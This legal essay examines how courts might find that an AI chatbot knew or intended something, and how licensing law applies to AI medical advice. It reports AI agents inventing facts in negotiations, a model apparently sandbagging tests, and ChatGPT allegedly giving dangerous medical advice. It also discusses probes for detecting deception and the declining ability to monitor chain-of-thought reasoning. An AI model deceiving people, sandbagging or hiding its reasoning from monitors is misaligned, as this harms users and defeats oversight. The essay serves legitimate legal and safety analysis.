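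Whichever test a court uses, it should not apply ascribed intent to punitive damages or insurance. Many liability policies exclude harm that the insured company expected or intended. A clinic's insurer could therefore refuse to pay for a "deliberate" bleed that no human had wanted, and the clinic might not have the money to pay the woman itself. With punitive damages, suppose her lawyers find an email in which a tester reports the warfarin answer and a manager replies that the launch can't wait. The company should then pay far more than it would for an honest oversight, which is possible only if the law still distinguishes what people actually knew from what they could have foreseen.

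## How a court could find that a machine knew or intended something

The EU's AI Act prohibits some "purposefully manipulative" techniques. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) reports that the European Commission reads this prohibition as covering AI systems that manipulate people even though no human meant them to. A court applying that rule would need evidence of what the system was trying to do, and an American court that accepted Nippon Life's argument about ChatGPT would need evidence of what ChatGPT knew.

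Lawyers and philosophers at the workshop disagreed about what such evidence would have to prove. Realists look for the mental state that the subject actually experiences, while interpretivists, like Dennett, assign whatever state best explains and predicts the subject's behaviour. Participants split evenly between these approaches for humans, but most preferred some form of interpretivism for AI, and many were sceptical of attributing mental states to AI at all. But no accepted test exists for conscious experience in a machine, so a judge who found that a chatbot knew something could only be making a finding about its functional understanding.

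In the blood-thinner example, "the chatbot knew" could mean several things. The model might have had the fact about bleeding stored somewhere. It might have used that fact while answering the woman. Or it might have internally represented its answer as false and given it anyway, which is the nearest thing to a lie. The correct exam answer is good evidence that the fact was stored, weak evidence that the model used it in her conversation, and almost no evidence of anything like a lie.

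| Evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest | What it could show about the warfarin answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's own account, given later | Almost nothing | Training shapes how chatbots describe themselves |
| The correct exam answer | The model had the fact stored | It may not have used the fact with the woman |
| Hundreds of reworded questions | What makes the warning appear or disappear | Mistakes and lies can look the same from outside |
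| A reading of the model's internal activity | The model represented its answer as false | The reading may be tracking something else |
| Written reasoning from her conversation that mentions the danger | The danger came up before the model answered | Silence proves nothing, and the company may not have kept the text |
| A change to the internal activity that changes the answer | The stored fact did, or did not, drive the answer | Requires the right version and a specialist |

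Some people cite what a chatbot says about itself as evidence of whether it has intentions. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), a sceptical article about AI and lawmaking, quotes ChatGPT's statement that it has no intentions, emotions or consciousness. The article has better arguments than this one. A developer can train a chatbot to claim or deny that it has intentions, so the claim would be no better as evidence than the denial.

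Rewording the question is much more useful, especially if the expert changes one thing at a time. Suppose the chatbot warns 90% of simulated patients who ask neutrally whether they can take ibuprofen with warfarin, but only 40% of those who add that their knee hurts terribly and they really hope the answer is yes. The expert would have learned that the model can give the warning when asked neutrally, and that a patient's hopes make it less likely to do so. That looks more like telling people what they want to hear than like ignorance. But it would also fit a model with such a weak grasp of the interaction that a hopeful tone is enough to cause a mistake.

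### What persistence proves

Gervais and Nay have the most developed legal argument for relying on behaviour. In their view, the law uses intent as a tool for deciding when words bind someone, how much to blame a person, and when to impose stricter duties. Their example from contract law is *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), in which a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had done so as a joke. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct had looked serious. On this view, a judge should ask whether treating an AI system's conduct as intentional would serve the purpose of the particular rule, and the answer could be yes in tort and no in criminal law.

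Gervais and Nay propose five factors. A court would consider how far the system chose its own methods, whether it kept pursuing a goal despite obstacles, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, whether anyone can explain its behaviour, and how risky the setting was. Only the first two help much in determining what the system was aiming at. The other three may be good reasons to make a company pay, but they are odd evidence of intent, since moving a chatbot from a cookery website to a hospital doesn't change what it is trying to do. Gervais and Nay accept that the factors do not establish intent as a fact about the machine. A judge who uses them should say so too, because otherwise the word "intentional" will sound like a factual finding that the court has not made.

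They also ran two experiments. In the first, an AI agent had to build a server with a login system while the researchers' software sabotaged the work with missing components, refused permissions, network conflicts and corrupted settings. In 50 trials that varied the order and severity of the failures, the agent never swapped its goal for an easier one and almost never just repeated a failed command. It completed the task most often under the worst conditions, apparently because small repairs could not work and it had to start again with a different approach, sometimes in another programming language. In some trials that counted as giving up, the agent had written a complete program but could not run it because of the sabotage.

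Zero changes of goal in 50 trials is striking, though it is consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%. Gervais and Nay compare the result to how criminal courts treat a defendant who adapts to obstacles. For example, a burglar who tries the window after finding the door locked did not enter the house by accident.

But the burglar chose to burgle, whereas the agent was given its goal in its instructions. Persistence is good evidence that a system is organised around a goal, but not that it represents the side effects of its actions, and liability often depends on those. An agent that keeps trying to build a server may or may not represent that its latest workaround will delete a stranger's files. To find out, the researchers would have needed trials in which the only way to reach the goal harmed somebody, and in which the agent had information about the harm only some of the time. If the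 agent stopped or changed course only when it had that information, this would be evidence that it was using the information.

The warfarin answer is harder still, because it was a single reply and there was no obstacle. An expert could create an obstacle by having a simulated patient object that her pharmacist told her to avoid ibuprofen. The chatbot might keep reassuring her, but so might a human adviser who sincerely believes something false. Menlove's refusal to take down his hay rick was just as ambiguous.

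The second experiment comes closer to showing knowledge. Two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. One was told to keep the cost down, keep its options open and obtain the source code, and the other to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. They agreed every time, usually in fewer than half the permitted rounds, on terms nobody had suggested to them. They also invented budget limits and costs that were not in their instructions. Gervais and Nay call this strategic deception.

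An agent that claims a spending limit when it was given no budget may be lying. But it might also be filling in a detail, as an actor would, because buyers in the negotiations it learned from usually had a budget. A better test would give the agent a real limit of, say, $100,000 and see whether it tells the seller that it can't go above $70,000. That statement would contradict information the agent had just received, and would be made to gain an advantage. A fraud case would need this kind of evidence.

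The experiments have other limits. Gervais and Nay did not run humans or simpler programs through the same tasks, and an AI coding tool designed, ran and provisionally evaluated both studies with little human direction. Nay also has a commercial interest in the subject. He founded Norm Ai and, in *The legal infrastructure for AI agents* (2026), describes it as building legal infrastructure for an economy largely run by AI agents. An opposing lawyer would raise all of these points, though none of them makes the results wrong.

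The results are more persuasive as evidence of what people knew. Once a company has read that agents invent facts in negotiations, it can hardly say it had no idea its own sales agent might do the same. Gervais and Nay also use the experiments to argue that published results make it harder for companies to deny knowing about a risk.

### Indicators and scores

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose three indicators for assessing mainly the human decisions behind an AI system. The system's goals stand in for intent, its ability to predict consequences stands in for foresight, and its safety features show how much care went into it. A court would hold the people who made the system that way responsible, not the system itself.

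The court would then draw a diagram of the people, companies and AI systems involved, with arrows showing who influenced whom, and label each arrow heavy, moderate or light. If a developer had rewarded a model for getting round copyright protection, its arrow would be heavy and the court would have strong evidence of intent. If it had rewarded the model for keeping users engaged whatever the consequences, the evidence would suggest recklessness or negligence.

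The indicator for foresight covers two very different kinds of evidence, the system's logs and its "embedded knowledge", meaning whatever the model absorbed from its training data. If the health chatbot's own safety filter had scored the warfarin conversation as high-risk and the company had ignored the scores, a jury could reasonably conclude that the company should have known of the risk. Mukherjee and Chang argue that a developer who trains a model on data reflecting known risks also can't later claim ignorance of them. That goes too far, because a large model's training data includes a good part of the internet, so the developer would be treated as knowing nearly everything, including many things that are false. The company can't plausibly deny knowing the risk of combining warfarin and ibuprofen anyway, since the warning is on the label.

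In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose a Functional Intentionality Test that scores a system from 0 to 4 on each of five qualities: purpose, foresight, volition (starting things without being told), commitment over time, and coherence. The average, with equal weights, places the system in one of five levels. An average below 1 is level 0, one from 3.0 up to 3.6 is level 3, and one of 3.6 or more is the top level. They designed the levels mainly to decide how much human oversight a system needs.

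An average may be reasonable for that purpose, but not for proving knowledge, because points for one quality can make up for the absence of another. A system that scored zero for foresight and full marks for the other four qualities would average 16 ÷ 5 = 3.2 and reach level 3, the second highest. A court asking whether the system anticipated a bleed would need the foresight score on its own, measured specifically for bleeding.

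Chiappetta and Mahari's only worked example is an imaginary contract-drafting assistant, which they score at about 3.0. That score is on the boundary between levels, so a rater who took one point off one quality would lower it to 2.8 and move the assistant to level 2. They acknowledge that they have not validated the test, that the reliability of human scoring is unresolved, and that systems might display the right behaviour only while being tested.

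| Proposal | What it looks at | How it scores | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gervais and Nay | Initiative, persistence, reliance, opacity, setting | A judge weighs the factors | 50 server trials and 100 negotiations |
| Mukherjee and Chang | Goals, prediction, safety features | Heavy, moderate or light links to people and companies | Worked case studies, no experiment |
| Chiappetta and Mahari | Purpose, foresight, volition, commitment, coherence | Average of five scores from 0 to 4 | One imaginary example |

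*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives a more mathematical measure. It compares how likely an agent made an outcome with the highest likelihood it could have achieved by acting differently. If the two are close, the agent behaved as though it was aiming at the outcome. The measure also includes a confidence level, which depends on how much the agent could influence events. The measure works best for a system like a driverless car, where an engineer can calculate the chance of a collision for each way of steering. With the chatbot, a sincere mistake would score about the same as a lie, because telling a warfarin patient that ibuprofen is safe raises her risk equally either way.

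Mukherjee and Chang's proposal is the most usable of these for a court because it leads to existing documents and to defendants who can pay. But it is a method for proving what people knew and intended, and it would work nearly as well if nobody described the machine as having goals.

### Looking inside the model

A model processes text as long lists of numbers. The probes in the Othello experiment read the state of the board from such numbers. To build a probe that detects falsehood, researchers feed the model thousands of statements they know to be true or false, record the numbers each one produces, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. They can then apply the probe to a new statement, such as the model's answer "ibuprofen is safe for you". If the probe classifies it as false, the model may have represented its own answer as false.

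Azaria and Mitchell's early probes averaged 71% to 83% accuracy, depending on the model, in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). Levinstein and Herrmann tested similar probes on slightly different sentences in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). Probes trained on plain statements failed when "not" was added to the same statements. A probe that had found the model's beliefs should have worked on both. These had probably found some other feature that correlated with truth in the training examples, such as how familiar a sentence sounds.

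Later probes did much better. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on a model's honest and dishonest answers about simple facts, then tested it in situations where the model acted deceptively, for example by concealing insider trading. With false alarms limited to 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. They still did not consider it a robust defence against deception.

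Those figures may not be good enough for a civil court. Suppose a health chatbot gives 2,000 wrong answers about drugs, and the model represents 100 of them as false while the other 1,900 are plain mistakes. A probe that catches 95% of the 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the 1,900 will flag 95 + 19 = 114 answers. If the woman's answer is one of them, the chance that the model represented it as false is 95 in 114, or 83%. But nobody measured the 1% on mistaken medical advice. If the false alarm rate there is 10%, the probe will flag 95 + 190 = 285 answers, and the chance drops to one in three. The woman would win on this point at 83% and lose at one in three, so her expert would have to measure the false alarm rate on this chatbot's medical mistakes.

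Even a perfect reading would not show that the model was using what the probe found. To test that, an expert would have to alter the model's internal activity, as in the Othello experiment. The woman's expert could record the activity at the point where the model has processed the two drug names in the exam question, then copy it into a rerun of her conversation. If the chatbot then gave a warning, the model had probably stored the fact but not used it when she asked.

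That result would hurt a deceit claim because it would mean the chatbot had failed to connect her question with something it had learned. It would help a claim in negligence or product liability because it suggests a software change could have brought out the warning. If instead the expert found that the chatbot had already represented the danger during her conversation, and that weakening some internal tendency to agree with users brought out the warning, the chatbot's answer would look more like a lie. Nobody has shown that they can make such findings reliably for a commercial chatbot's advice on drug interactions.

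### Written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the health chatbot had written something like "ibuprofen raises bleeding risk with warfarin, but she wants reassurance" before answering the woman, that line would be the most persuasive exhibit in the case. Jurors could understand it on their own, but they would need an expert to tell them how far to trust it.

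*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes a model's written reasoning as an incomplete record that offers some insight into how AI agents think and what goals they have. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints into multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. So if the chatbot's written reasoning doesn't mention bleeding, that is very weak evidence that bleeding played no part in the answer. A mention is more informative, but it shows only that the danger came up, not why the chatbot then reassured her.

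*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes why a model gave an answer from the steps it took to reach it. A deceit claim depends mostly on why the model gave the answer. As the title indicates, reading a model's reasoning can mislead an observer even when the model had to write that reasoning to reach its answer.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes a chain of five conditions that must all hold for the text to be useful. If, for illustration, each held 90% of the time and independently of the others, all five would hold together about 59% of the time.

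The prospects for this kind of evidence are getting worse. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests leading models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* by Wang and colleagues (2026) links part of the problem to general improvements in models, which increasingly let them reason without writing their reasoning down. A court could therefore have better evidence of this kind about a chatbot from 2025 than about its more capable successor.

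The woman might not get the text. *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveyed AI companies' documentation, found that OpenAI gave outside customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, while Anthropic's default varied by model and for some models left the reasoning out. A clinic that bought access to such a model may never have had the full text, so her lawyers would have to get it from the developer, if the developer kept it. American state laws on AI safety require developers to report incidents but don't specify what evidence to preserve, according to *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026).

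O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability. This is a serious concern when agents break into computer systems over several days and investigators have to reconstruct what happened. Monitoring matters much less for the woman's negligence claim, because her question and the chatbot's answer are enough to show what went wrong.

### How courts infer intent in people and companies

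Courts can't observe a person's intent directly, so they infer it from what the person did, had been told and stood to gain, and from any attempt to cover it up. In *Spies v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court said a jury could infer an intent to evade tax from conduct such as keeping a double set of books or destroying records. Defenders of behavioural tests say it would be unfair to demand more proof of intent for a machine.

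The comparison is reasonable, but when jurors infer a state of mind from conduct, they rely on knowledge from their own lives, such as why people hide account books, and hardly notice doing so. Nobody has that kind of experience with language models, and the potemkin results described earlier show how badly human expectations can fail. Jurors would need research on what a given behaviour usually indicates in a model, and for most behaviours that research does not exist.

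However, machines have one large advantage over people as sources of evidence, because an expert can rerun their decisions under different conditions. This can be done with the chatbot in an afternoon, whereas nobody could test whether Menlove would have taken the rick down in 1836 if his insurance policy had been different.

Courts rely mostly on documents to decide what a company knew or intended. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), about a Ford Pinto that caught fire after a collision, crash tests and cost estimates showed that managers knew the fuel tank was vulnerable and roughly how little a fix would cost. The court didn't need to ask what Ford itself experienced. For a chatbot, the equivalent evidence is the tests its developer ran, the behaviour the developer rewarded, and the complaints the developer received.

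Courts also treat some people as knowing a fact that they avoided learning, a doctrine called **wilful blindness**. The leading American case, *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), involved a company that copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer whether its product infringed any patents, without telling him that it was a copy. The Supreme Court held that defendants are wilfully blind only if they believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Gervais and Nay suggest that the doctrine could apply to companies that decline to stress-test an opaque system. It could apply to some of them, but a company that never thought of testing the warfarin question has only been careless. A manager who cancelled the drug-interaction tests because she expected bad results would be wilfully blind, and a rule about knowledge has to cover her, because otherwise it would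 reward companies for not testing.

The doctrine does not obviously apply to the chatbot itself. The chatbot could fail to look up an interaction, but it would be strange to say that it did so to avoid finding out.

Sceptics have two further strong objections to evidence about the machine. The first is that developers can train the markers in or out. Most would do it by accident. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that training that rewards the wrong thing can make the written reasoning less informative. It also lists other causes, including pressure from monitors and reasoning that leaks into the grading. A company worried about lawsuits could do it on purpose, by rewarding a chatbot for reasoning that always sounds careful and never mentions a danger it doesn't act on. The chatbot would look better in court, but its advice would be the same.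 This is harder to do with human employees, who can tell a jury that they were ordered not to write things down.

The other objection is that experts will disagree, as they already do. In the discussion under *Why did my model do that*, an online report on diagnosing models' bad behaviour, researchers argue about whether OpenAI's o3 has an innocent explanation for "sandbagging", or performing poorly on tests, apparently on purpose. One of them urges extreme caution about concluding either that a model has bad aims or that it is merely confused. Hired experts, unlike these researchers, would also have a client to please. If a chatbot's answers vary with the wording of the question, each side could find wordings that suit its case.

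American federal judges decide whether to admit scientific evidence partly by considering whether the method has been tested and what its error rate is. Many courts exclude polygraph results, and in 1998 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on them in military trials, noting that there was no consensus on their reliability. Probes are probably better than polygraphs, since researchers can check them against models instructed to lie. But AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. A judge could reasonably exclude a probe reading today if the expert could not give an error rate for the kind of mistake in dispute.

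A judge could avoid some of the disagreement by appointing one neutral expert, having both sides agree on the wordings and the number of runs before anyone sees a result, and ordering the company to preserve the version the woman used. Repeated questioning would then be solid evidence of how the chatbot behaves. It would most likely show that the chatbot could produce the right warning but often didn't when patients asked in their own words. It would probably not settle whether the model represented the answer it gave her as false, and she has the burden of proof on that issue.

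## AI systems that give medical, legal or therapeutic advice

Courts judge a pharmacist's advice by what a competent pharmacist would have done, not by what she was thinking. American courts often take this rule from section 299A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. As quoted by USLegal, the section requires someone who undertakes to provide services in a profession or trade to exercise "the skill and knowledge normally possessed by members of that profession or ...", unless he represents that he has more or less.

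The standard therefore depends on what the person offers to do. A chiropractor who offers only chiropractic is not at fault for failing to give a drug that any junior doctor would have given. But someone who does a doctor's work without a licence must do it as well as a doctor would. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), an unlicensed New York chiropractor treated a woman who then became paralysed. The state's highest court held that he had accepted the standards of people who offer treatment lawfully by offering it himself.

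Section 299A imposes a duty to *exercise* knowledge, so its use of the word "knowledge" does not make liability depend on understanding. A pharmacist who knew that warfarin and ibuprofen interact but forgot to tell the patient has breached the duty, while one who never learned about the interaction but read the warning to the patient off her screen has not. The chatbot's correct exam answer in the blood-thinner example is therefore no defence.

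### Has the company offered a professional's services?

Section 299A applies only to those who undertake to provide a professional service. Offering a chatbot for free doesn't by itself exempt the company. Advocate Magazine's *Absent a special relationship between plaintiff and defendant* explains that in California a person who takes on a service for someone else can owe a duty of care whether or not anyone pays.

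It is harder to say whether a company provides a professional service when its software gives the advice. The company could say that it supplies a general tool, like a publisher, and that none of its employees saw the woman's question. She could reply that, unlike a publisher, the company's software asked her what medicines she takes.

Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) describes how ChatGPT gradually came to offer one user medical help. Scott Winters, a pastor, began using it in June 2024 for questions about geography, politics and the Bible. In October he asked why his thigh went numb, and ChatGPT listed possible causes and told him to consult a healthcare provider. By February 2025 it was interpreting a prostate test, asking whether the results were his own, and offering to help with a treatment plan.

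According to the complaint, ChatGPT later diagnosed him with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure. It told him to stay in his recliner and said his dizzy spells would count as serious only after he had eight to ten more. On 13 July 2025, hours after ChatGPT had attributed tenderness in his groin to an old ailment, blood clots blocked arteries in both his lungs and nearly killed him. His doctors, according to the complaint, thought his immobility had probably caused the clots.

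If those allegations are true, ChatGPT did much of what a doctor does in a consultation, and a court could reasonably find that OpenAI had offered more than a reference tool. That finding would be easier to reach for a clinic that replaces its pharmacist's advice line with a chatbot, and harder for a general-purpose assistant that answers one passing question about a painkiller.

This matters most to the five people a year who would still bleed after the health chatbot's company installed its first safeguard. They lose in ordinary negligence. But if the company undertook to do a pharmacist's job, a court could treat each answer as the company's own professional advice. All five would then win, because no competent pharmacist would have approved the drug combination. The company could argue that it promised only to take care in building the service, and American courts have not settled which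 view is right.

Making a company pay for every such answer is close to strict liability, which seemed too harsh as a general rule of negligence. It is fairer when the company has told patients they can ask its chatbot instead of a pharmacist, because the company chose that comparison and could have promised less.

### What a disclaimer does

A company can use a disclaimer to promise less skill. Under section 299A, a person who represents that he has less skill than a professional lowers the standard he has to meet. A disclaimer of this kind is different from an agreement by a patient to give up her right to sue. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), California's Supreme Court refused to enforce an agreement that a hospital had required patients to sign before admission, waiving any claim for negligence.

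A disclaimer that describes the service has a better chance of holding up, but only if the description is accurate. The on-screen label in Winters's case warned that ChatGPT "can make mistakes" and told users to check important information. Winters alleges that as his conversations grew longer, ChatGPT advised him to consult a professional less often but kept offering personal treatment plans. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). A jury would have to compare that intention with the messages Winters received.

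According to the complaint, OpenAI changed its usage policy in October 2025, three months after the embolism, to forbid using its products for personalised medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. A rule like this does little to lower the standard if most users never read it and the chatbot keeps offering the forbidden service. A notice in the conversation that read "this system does not understand medicine and may approve dangerous combinations" would do far more to lower it, but few companies would want to print that next to an advertisement for health advice.

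### Who may practise a profession

Many American states once let almost anyone practise law. Kalish mentions an 1842 New Hampshire law that gave the right to every citizen over 21, and Indiana's 1851 constitution, which gave it to every voter. Illinois required a licence, and in 1841 its Supreme Court rejected a legal document signed by a claimant's unlicensed agent, describing the licensing law as protection against "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders".

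Medicine had a similar history. Many states repealed their medical licensing laws before the Civil War and brought them back afterwards. In *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889), the US Supreme Court upheld one of the new laws, reasoning that few patients can judge a doctor's learning for themselves and so must rely on the licence. The woman had the same problem judging the chatbot, whose wrong answer probably sounded as confident as a right one.

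Early licensing laws used the word "persons" because legislators were thinking of individual pretenders. By the late nineteenth century, Kalish explains, lawyers also faced competition from corporations that did legal work without them. Illinois responded with the 1917 ban on corporate legal services, which Nippon did not use. The state's courts reached a similar result for dentistry in *Dr. Allison, Dentist, Inc. v. Allison* (1935). They reasoned that a profession requires honesty and loyalty to patients as well as knowledge and skill, and that no corporation can have these personal qualities. California's medical licensing law defines a "person" to include a corporation but lets only human beings hold a licence, so a company can commit the offence of practising medicine without one.

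The same California law forbids unlicensed persons to diagnose, treat or prescribe for any physical or mental condition. It defines diagnosis as using any method or device to find out whether someone has a disorder, and expressly includes using a machine and telling the person the result. The definition was written long before chatbots, but it fits what Winters says happened to him fairly well.

For legal advice, courts have often drawn the line at advice about a particular person's problem. In 1967 New York's highest court let Norman Dacey keep selling *How to Avoid Probate!*, a book of forms and instructions, because he was not advising any individual reader. Forty years later, in *In re Reynoso*, a federal appeals court in California held that the business behind a website that prepared bankruptcy papers had practised law without a licence. Customers typed in their details, and the software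 determined where to put them and which legal exemptions to claim. The website had advertised that its software knew the law, and the judges counted this against the business as a show of expertise, without needing to consider whether software can know anything.

### Acts or judgement

*Reynoso* treats a licensing law as a ban on acts. If a person without a licence may not do something, a company may not do it through software either. On this reading, Nippon Life's licensing claim against OpenAI would not depend on what ChatGPT knew. Kalish thinks the case would be easy to decide if a friend had given Dela Torre the same help.

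Another reading is that only someone who exercises professional judgement can practise a profession. *Lola v. Skadden* (2015) gives this reading some support. David Lola, a lawyer paid by the hour through an agency to review documents, claimed overtime, which federal law denies to people practising law. He said he had only looked for search terms and sorted documents into categories. A federal appeals court let his claim proceed. It noted that both sides agreed that someone who does only tasks a machine could do on its own is not practising law.

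A chatbot company could argue from this that nothing its machine does is legal practice. But the judges were describing routine sorting in 2015. If a task stopped being legal practice whenever a machine could do it, a licensing law would cover less as machines improved, and nothing once they could do a lawyer's whole job.

A court that accepted that practice takes human judgement could conclude either that a system without judgement falls outside the law or that it breaks the law by taking a professional's place. The premise led to a result like the second in *Allison*, where it was a reason to keep corporations out of dentistry altogether. A finding about whether the chatbot understands wouldn't settle which conclusion is right.

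The purpose of licensing favours the reading based on acts, because unskilled advice injures patients whether or not the adviser has a mind. A company should not be able to avoid the law by showing that its product has no judgement. But a ban on acts covers good advice as well as bad. Winters asks the court to make OpenAI build in refusals for questions about diagnosis and treatment. Such refusals would have stopped a health chatbot from telling the woman that ibuprofen was safe, but they might also have stopped it from warning her against it.

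### The suits over unlicensed medicine

Winters sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in July 2026. In his complaint, he uses both readings of the licensing laws. He accuses OpenAI of practising medicine through ChatGPT's answers and also argues that California's laws require medical services to include "human judgment".

The licensing claim could help him prove negligence. In California, a court presumes a defendant was careless if it broke a law, the violation caused the injury, and the law was meant to protect people like the claimant from that kind of harm. OpenAI would then have to prove it took reasonable care.

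The difficulty is showing that the lack of a licence caused the injury. In *Brown v. Shyne*, the court held that the missing licence was not itself evidence of negligence, since a licence would not have made the chiropractor more skilful. New York's legislature later changed that rule for people who practise medicine without authority, but the reasoning has some force. Winters was injured because the advice was bad, and the same advice from a licensed doctor would have made him just as ill.

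Winters also relies on California's law against AI systems that imply they have a licence. That part of his claim looks weak because the law took effect on 1 January 2026, more than five months after his embolism.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to produce phrases such as "I understand", knowing that users would not realise that a program had generated them "without genuine understanding of human safety needs". A separate claim for fraudulent business practices alleges that ChatGPT promised emotional support that depended on feelings it could not have.

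In California, a business practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive a reasonable consumer. Winters can therefore argue that OpenAI had no good basis for presenting ChatGPT as a caring companion, and that this led people to trust its medical advice. This argument would not require a jury to decide whether ChatGPT has feelings, as a literal reading of the fraud claim would.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* describes a May 2026 complaint alleging that ChatGPT helped a user choose drugs, recommended doses, and so practised medicine without a licence. That complaint casts doubt on a description, repeated in The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice*, of the case covered there as the first known suit to argue that a general-purpose chatbot should be liable for bad medical advice.

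The suit mentioned earlier, over a schedule for coming off epilepsy medicine, raises the same issue. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Dupré, 2026) reports that it concerns Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer who was sending ChatGPT more than 1,500 messages a week by 2025. When she asked about cutting her antidepressant pills without telling her doctor, ChatGPT told her she could and called this "self-initiated dosage adjustment", a term that several medical professionals had never heard. She later died of a seizure.

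California exempts some unlicensed healers from its medical licensing law if they tell clients they have no licence. The exemption doesn't cover a healer who recommends stopping prescription drugs, so even a clear disclaimer might not have helped OpenAI with the advice Wan's family describes. That exclusion wouldn't apply to the blood-thinner example, where the chatbot told the woman to add an over-the-counter drug, not to stop her warfarin.

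Other claimants make similar arguments about mental health. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) covers a suit alleging that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment. According to Deccan Chronicle's *California Man With Bipolar Disorder Says ChatGPT Fueled Delusions*, Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder, alleges that conversations with ChatGPT turned a manic episode into a delusion that lasted weeks and led him to attempt suicide. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) combines product claims with a negligence claim under California's business code.

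In an earlier suit, the claimants alleged that ChatGPT in effect practised psychotherapy by using "clinical empathy" and open-ended questions to change how people felt and behaved. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) called the theories in these cases untested. One problem with this theory is that a good friend, a priest or a novelist might do the same. Therapists also diagnose people and plan their treatment, and a claim focused on those acts would be easier to limit.

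### Officials and false credentials

Regulators can act before anyone proves an injury. In 2026 Pennsylvania accused a company whose chatbots play fictional characters of breaking the state's Medical Practice Act, and asked for an injunction but no damages. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) notes that Pennsylvania had no statute on AI in health care and relied on its ordinary ban on practicing medicine without a license, an approach other states could copy. The company answered that its characters are for entertainment and that every chat has "prominent disclaimers".

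That defence is reasonable for an obviously fictional character, such as a wizard. It is much weaker if a character claims to be a licensed psychiatrist and then discusses the user's real symptoms, because the user has received two contradictory statements and only one is about the advice. In 2025, Texas's attorney general opened an investigation into Meta and Character.AI for allegedly presenting chatbots as mental health tools.

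The company DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising in the United States, alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence. The commission had to show only that DoNotPay had no grounds for comparing its service with a lawyer, not that the service lacked a lawyer's understanding.

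### Four approaches in the states

California's AB 489, which Winters cites, extends existing bans on misleading professional titles to companies that develop or deploy AI. It also forbids wording, in advertisements or in the system's own output, that implies a licensed human is providing the advice. This addresses a real danger, since people trust a doctor more than a program, but the law doesn't regulate the quality of the advice. A chatbot that calls itself "Dr Lee" can break the law even if its advice is perfect, and terrible advice can be legal under AB 489 if the chatbot makes clear that it is a program.

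Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. Self-help material is exempt if it isn't presented as therapy. A chatbot that provided therapy on its own would break this law even if it got better results than most therapists.

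One argument for banning AI therapy is that therapy may depend on a relationship with someone who understands, so a program can't provide it however well it performs. Legislators who accept this argument are judging that a whole class of systems lacks genuine understanding, so courts don't have to decide the question in every case. A simpler argument is that a human therapist can call for help and can lose her licence, and both matter to a suicidal client whether or not a program can understand.

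A New York bill, S7263, would make a chatbot's owner liable for advice that, if a person gave it, would amount to unlicensed practice of medicine, law or certain other professions. This test would avoid the dispute about who can practise. Injured users could sue for damages, and the owner could not escape liability just by telling them that they were talking to a machine. The bill resembles Ramakrishnan's proposed duty, except that the owner could be liable without having been careless.

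In January 2026, Utah began a trial to test how competently software from a company called Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. The trial excludes some riskier drugs, such as those for pain and attention disorders. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software renews prescriptions in that class without their review.

| Approach | What it depends on | Effect on the blood-thinner example |
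|---|---|---|
| California's AB 489 | Appearance: does the system imply that a licensed human is advising? | None, unless the chatbot or its advertising implied a licence |
| Illinois's therapy law | Acts: is anyone offering therapy without a licensed professional? | None, because the advice was not therapy |
| New York's bill | Acts: would a human need a licence to give this advice? | A possible claim for damages, even if the chatbot had a disclaimer |
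| Utah's trial | Competence, within a narrow task | None directly, but a similar review might have found the error |

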